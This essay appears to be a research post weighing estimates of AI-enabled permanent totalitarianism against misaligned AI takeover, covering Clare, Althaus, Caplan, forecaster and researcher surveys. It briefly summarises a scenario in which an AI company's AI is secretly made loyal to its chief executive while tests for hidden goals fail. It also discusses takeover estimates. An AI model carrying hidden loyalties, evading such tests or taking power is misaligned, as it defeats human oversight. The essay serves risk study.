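Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI concentrates power very quickly. If it does, the technology has an 85% chance of existing, somebody has an 85% chance of trying, and an attempt has a 21% chance of succeeding. If it doesn't, the chances are 10%, 10% and 1%. The averages are Clare's 25%, 25% and 5%, which multiply to 0.3%. But the risk in this example is 3%, nearly ten times as high, because the favourable conditions tend to occur together. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened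 gives 25%, 61% and 20%, which multiply to 3%.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. AI that would help a dictator would also help his rivals, and people might guard against tyranny most carefully once they saw it was possible. 80,000 Hours adds in its article on extreme power concentration that fear of misaligned AI could deter people from trying to seize power with it. Still, a large lead in AI would raise all three of Clare's probabilities, so the dependence probably raises the risk overall.

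A figure as small as 1 in 30,000 is also unreliable because the calculation may be mistaken. If there were a 5% chance that the reasoning was badly wrong, and the real risk in that case were 2%, the overall risk would be about 0.1%, or thirty times the original figure.

### Althaus's criticism

David Althaus, who has written on the risks from malevolent leaders, agreed that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all of humanity's future, or even most of it. But he thought 1 in 30,000 was far too low for the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a sizeable part of it and cause astronomical suffering there. He said the chance might be more than 1%, but that he had not thought much about the number.

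Althaus disagreed mainly with Clare's claim that most countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela do to some extent now. He guessed that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of the world's output. If they kept that share and never reformed, a coalition of them would control a similar share of the future. Free countries might leave such a coalition alone if defence were easier than attack, or if they were unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to free other people.

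He also worried about fanatics, because their ideologies treat doubt as evil. A fanatic might use advanced AI to make the world fit his beliefs, rather than to correct his mistaken ones, as many people hope rulers would. Some of those beliefs call for extreme punishment. In a pilot survey that Althaus ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence about what anyone would do with power, but it suggests that the wish for such punishment is not confined to a few sadists.

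Another reader doubted that the autocracies would stay together. They share no ideology, and the reader expected their alliance to dissolve if the United States stopped acting as the world's policeman, much as the victors of the Second World War split into two blocs. Althaus replied that a shared hatred of Western secular democracy could hold them together. Hitler's attack on Stalin less than two years after their pact is some evidence for the reader's view. But a conflict between autocracies would free their subjects only if a better government won.

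### Caplan's thousand years

Caplan's 5% is the probability that a lasting totalitarian world government begins at some point in the next thousand years. His estimate depends on technology as well as on the number of countries. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he would lower it to 3% if parents stayed free to choose, and raise it to 10% if governments regulated the screening extensively, presumably because they could use it to breed obedience.

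He puts the risk at 25% under a single world government and 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall. If those were the only possibilities, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a world government. Including cases in between, where the number of countries falls but more than one remains, would lower that implied chance.

Caplan's 5% over ten centuries averages about 0.5% per century, close to Clare's 0.3%. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Caplan was thinking mainly of political unification and Clare mainly of AI. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over his estimate, and that anyone his chapter frightened about their own future was taking him too seriously.

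### Forecasts of coups and democratic decline

More recent forecasts mostly concern events that could lead to a permanent tyranny. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, guess at the chance that the head of an AI company would use AI to become dictator. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, assuming that no AI takeover occurs, and would be higher if they also counted a small group taking power.

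In the story that accompanies these figures, the chief executive secretly makes his company's AI loyal to him and ends up controlling the president from behind the scenes. For this to work, alignment must succeed while tests for hidden goals fail, one company must have a commanding lead, and its head must want power badly enough. The group admits there is some tension between the first two conditions. It also thinks a worried government could prevent such a coup much more easily than misalignment.

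The story ends in a dictatorship with peace, prosperity and a cult of personality, but the dictatorship is not clearly totalitarian. If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, the group's range becomes 1.8% to 18% overall. If one in ten of these dictatorships became totalitarian and permanent, the chance of a permanent tyranny by this route would be about 0.2% to 2%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the group's estimate needs some such reduction before it can be compared with Clare's.

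The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts, made between May and June 2026, of a less extreme danger, that large democracies become authoritarian. The median expert expected China and Russia to remain the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies until about 2040. If AI progressed rapidly, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies on that list would become authoritarian by then, and a 5% chance that at least three would. An authoritarian government can be far from totalitarian, and voters or protesters may remove it. But more authoritarian governments among the largest economies would mean more rulers with the means to try to make their rule permanent.

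The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that almost 70% of respondents expected the leading AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Respondents' main concerns included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators.

### The chance of an AI takeover

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Estimates in surveys of AI researchers have since moved closer to his.

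Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2023 it asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%.

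The median researcher therefore became more worried, but researchers still disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is slightly too strong, because about half the respondents gave at least 10%, which is very high for a disaster on this scale.

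The survey has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but researchers with very different estimates of the risk could want a slowdown.

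Other groups' estimates depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Most people who attend such a meeting already believe the risk is large. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

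Most of these estimates may also include some of the risk of permanent AI-enabled totalitarianism. If a dictator used AI to rule everyone permanently, nearly all of humanity would have lost power because of AI, so some respondents would presumably have counted it, while others would not because a human would still be in charge. Nobody knows how much of the 10% comes from this scenario.

### Putting the estimates together

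| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's earlier figure | A totalitarian regime uses AI to control the world permanently | No fixed limit | 1 in 30,000 |
| Clare's current figure | A leader or group entrenches totalitarian rule | About a century | 0.3% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls part of the future and causes vast suffering | No fixed limit | Perhaps over 1% |
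| Caplan, 2008 | A world totalitarian government lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |
| AI Futures Project | The head of an AI company becomes dictator, if there is no AI takeover | Not stated | 2% to 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | At least two more leading democracies become authoritarian, if AI progress is rapid | By 2040 | About 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | A century | 10% |
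| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | Median 10% |
| Meeting of existential-risk leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | By 2100 | Median 25% |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills everyone | A decade | About 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

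The 25% for democratic decline isn't comparable to the 10% for AI takeover, because the democracies might recover within a few years. The AI Futures Project's range applies only if AI doesn't take over, so it is higher than the equivalent unconditional estimate would be. The death toll in the last row would include deaths from a pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help, but it wouldn't capture a takeover in which everyone survived. Clare's current figure and Ord's are the most comparable, since both are for a permanent loss within about a century.

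To match the expected loss from a 10% chance of takeover, permanent totalitarianism would have to be 3,000 times as bad as takeover if its probability is 1 in 30,000, 32 times as bad at Clare's current figure, or twice as bad at Caplan's 5%. But Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, while the takeover estimate covers a hundred. At Caplan's average rate per century, totalitarianism would have to be about 20 times as bad.

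The answer is almost as sensitive to the estimate for AI takeover. If Clare's 0.3% is right, a researcher who puts the chance of takeover at 1% needs a loss ratio of only about 3 for permanent totalitarianism to have the larger expected loss, while one who puts it at 25% needs about 80. If correlated steps raise the risk of tyranny to 3%, as in the example above, a 10% chance of takeover needs a ratio of about 3. If the two outcomes are equally bad (a ratio of 1), totalitarianism has the larger expected loss in only one combination of these estimates, with takeover at 1% and tyranny at 3%. Someone who thinks tyranny would be ten times as bad could reach the same ranking with much less unusual estimates.

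The catastrophe with the smaller expected loss can still deserve more of any additional work. At the February meeting, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, while respondents on average leaned slightly towards fewer for misaligned AI. A critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen people with similar views, and that widely read memos for the meeting had argued for this change. A separate reason for the change is that 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled concentration of power. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and misaligned AI takeover is 32 times as likely as totalitarianism, a year spent on preventing totalitarianism does as much good as a year spent on preventing misaligned takeover only if it cuts the risk by a proportion 32 times as large. This might be true in a field with so few people, but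 nobody has measured it.
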